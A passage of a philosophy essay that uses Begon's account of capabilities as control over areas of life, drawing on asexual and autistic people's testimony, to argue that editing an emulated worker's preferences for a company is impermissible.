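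Begon thinks Nussbaum can answer most of these critics, because someone who dislikes laughter can still agree that it matters in other people's lives. She thinks Nussbaum has more trouble answering people who cannot do something on the list and live well without it. Asexual people do not desire sex, and some autistic people cannot form attachments in the way Nussbaum describes. One asexual person said "there's nothing to fix because we're not broken". Offering such people a cure on the grounds that a dignified life requires the missing ability is insulting, even if they are free to refuse.

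The fixed worker could say the same, and the company would want to quote it. But an asexual person who says this could have been dissatisfied with her life, whereas the editor made the worker defend its condition whatever that condition was like. The worker's testimony is therefore much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

Begon's solution is to treat capabilities as control over important areas of life, instead of opportunities for particular functionings. Asexual people need control over their relationships even though they do not need an opportunity for sexual satisfaction. Some have romantic partners, some have sex for a partner's sake, and some do neither.

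The capability approach lets us criticise the edit without saying that singing is better than doing invoices. The objection would be that somebody else had settled what the edited worker does with its time, friendships and leisure. Begon says that few impairments leave a person with only one option in an area of life, and that artificially reducing someone to one is impermissible. The editor has done almost exactly that in nearly every area of the worker's life.

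Begon wants people to be able to form their own view of a good life as well as pursue it. The fixed worker can only pursue the view it was given, so it fails this standard even though it always gets what it prefers, which the company could call perfect control. Begon admits that her standard assumes autonomy is valuable, but she thinks any liberal theory must assume this. She also allows people to use their control to choose a life that leaves them little of it. That exception could cover an emulation that truly chose the edit for itself, but not a copy whose original agreed to the edit on its behalf, or a worker whose wants engineers fixed when they built it.
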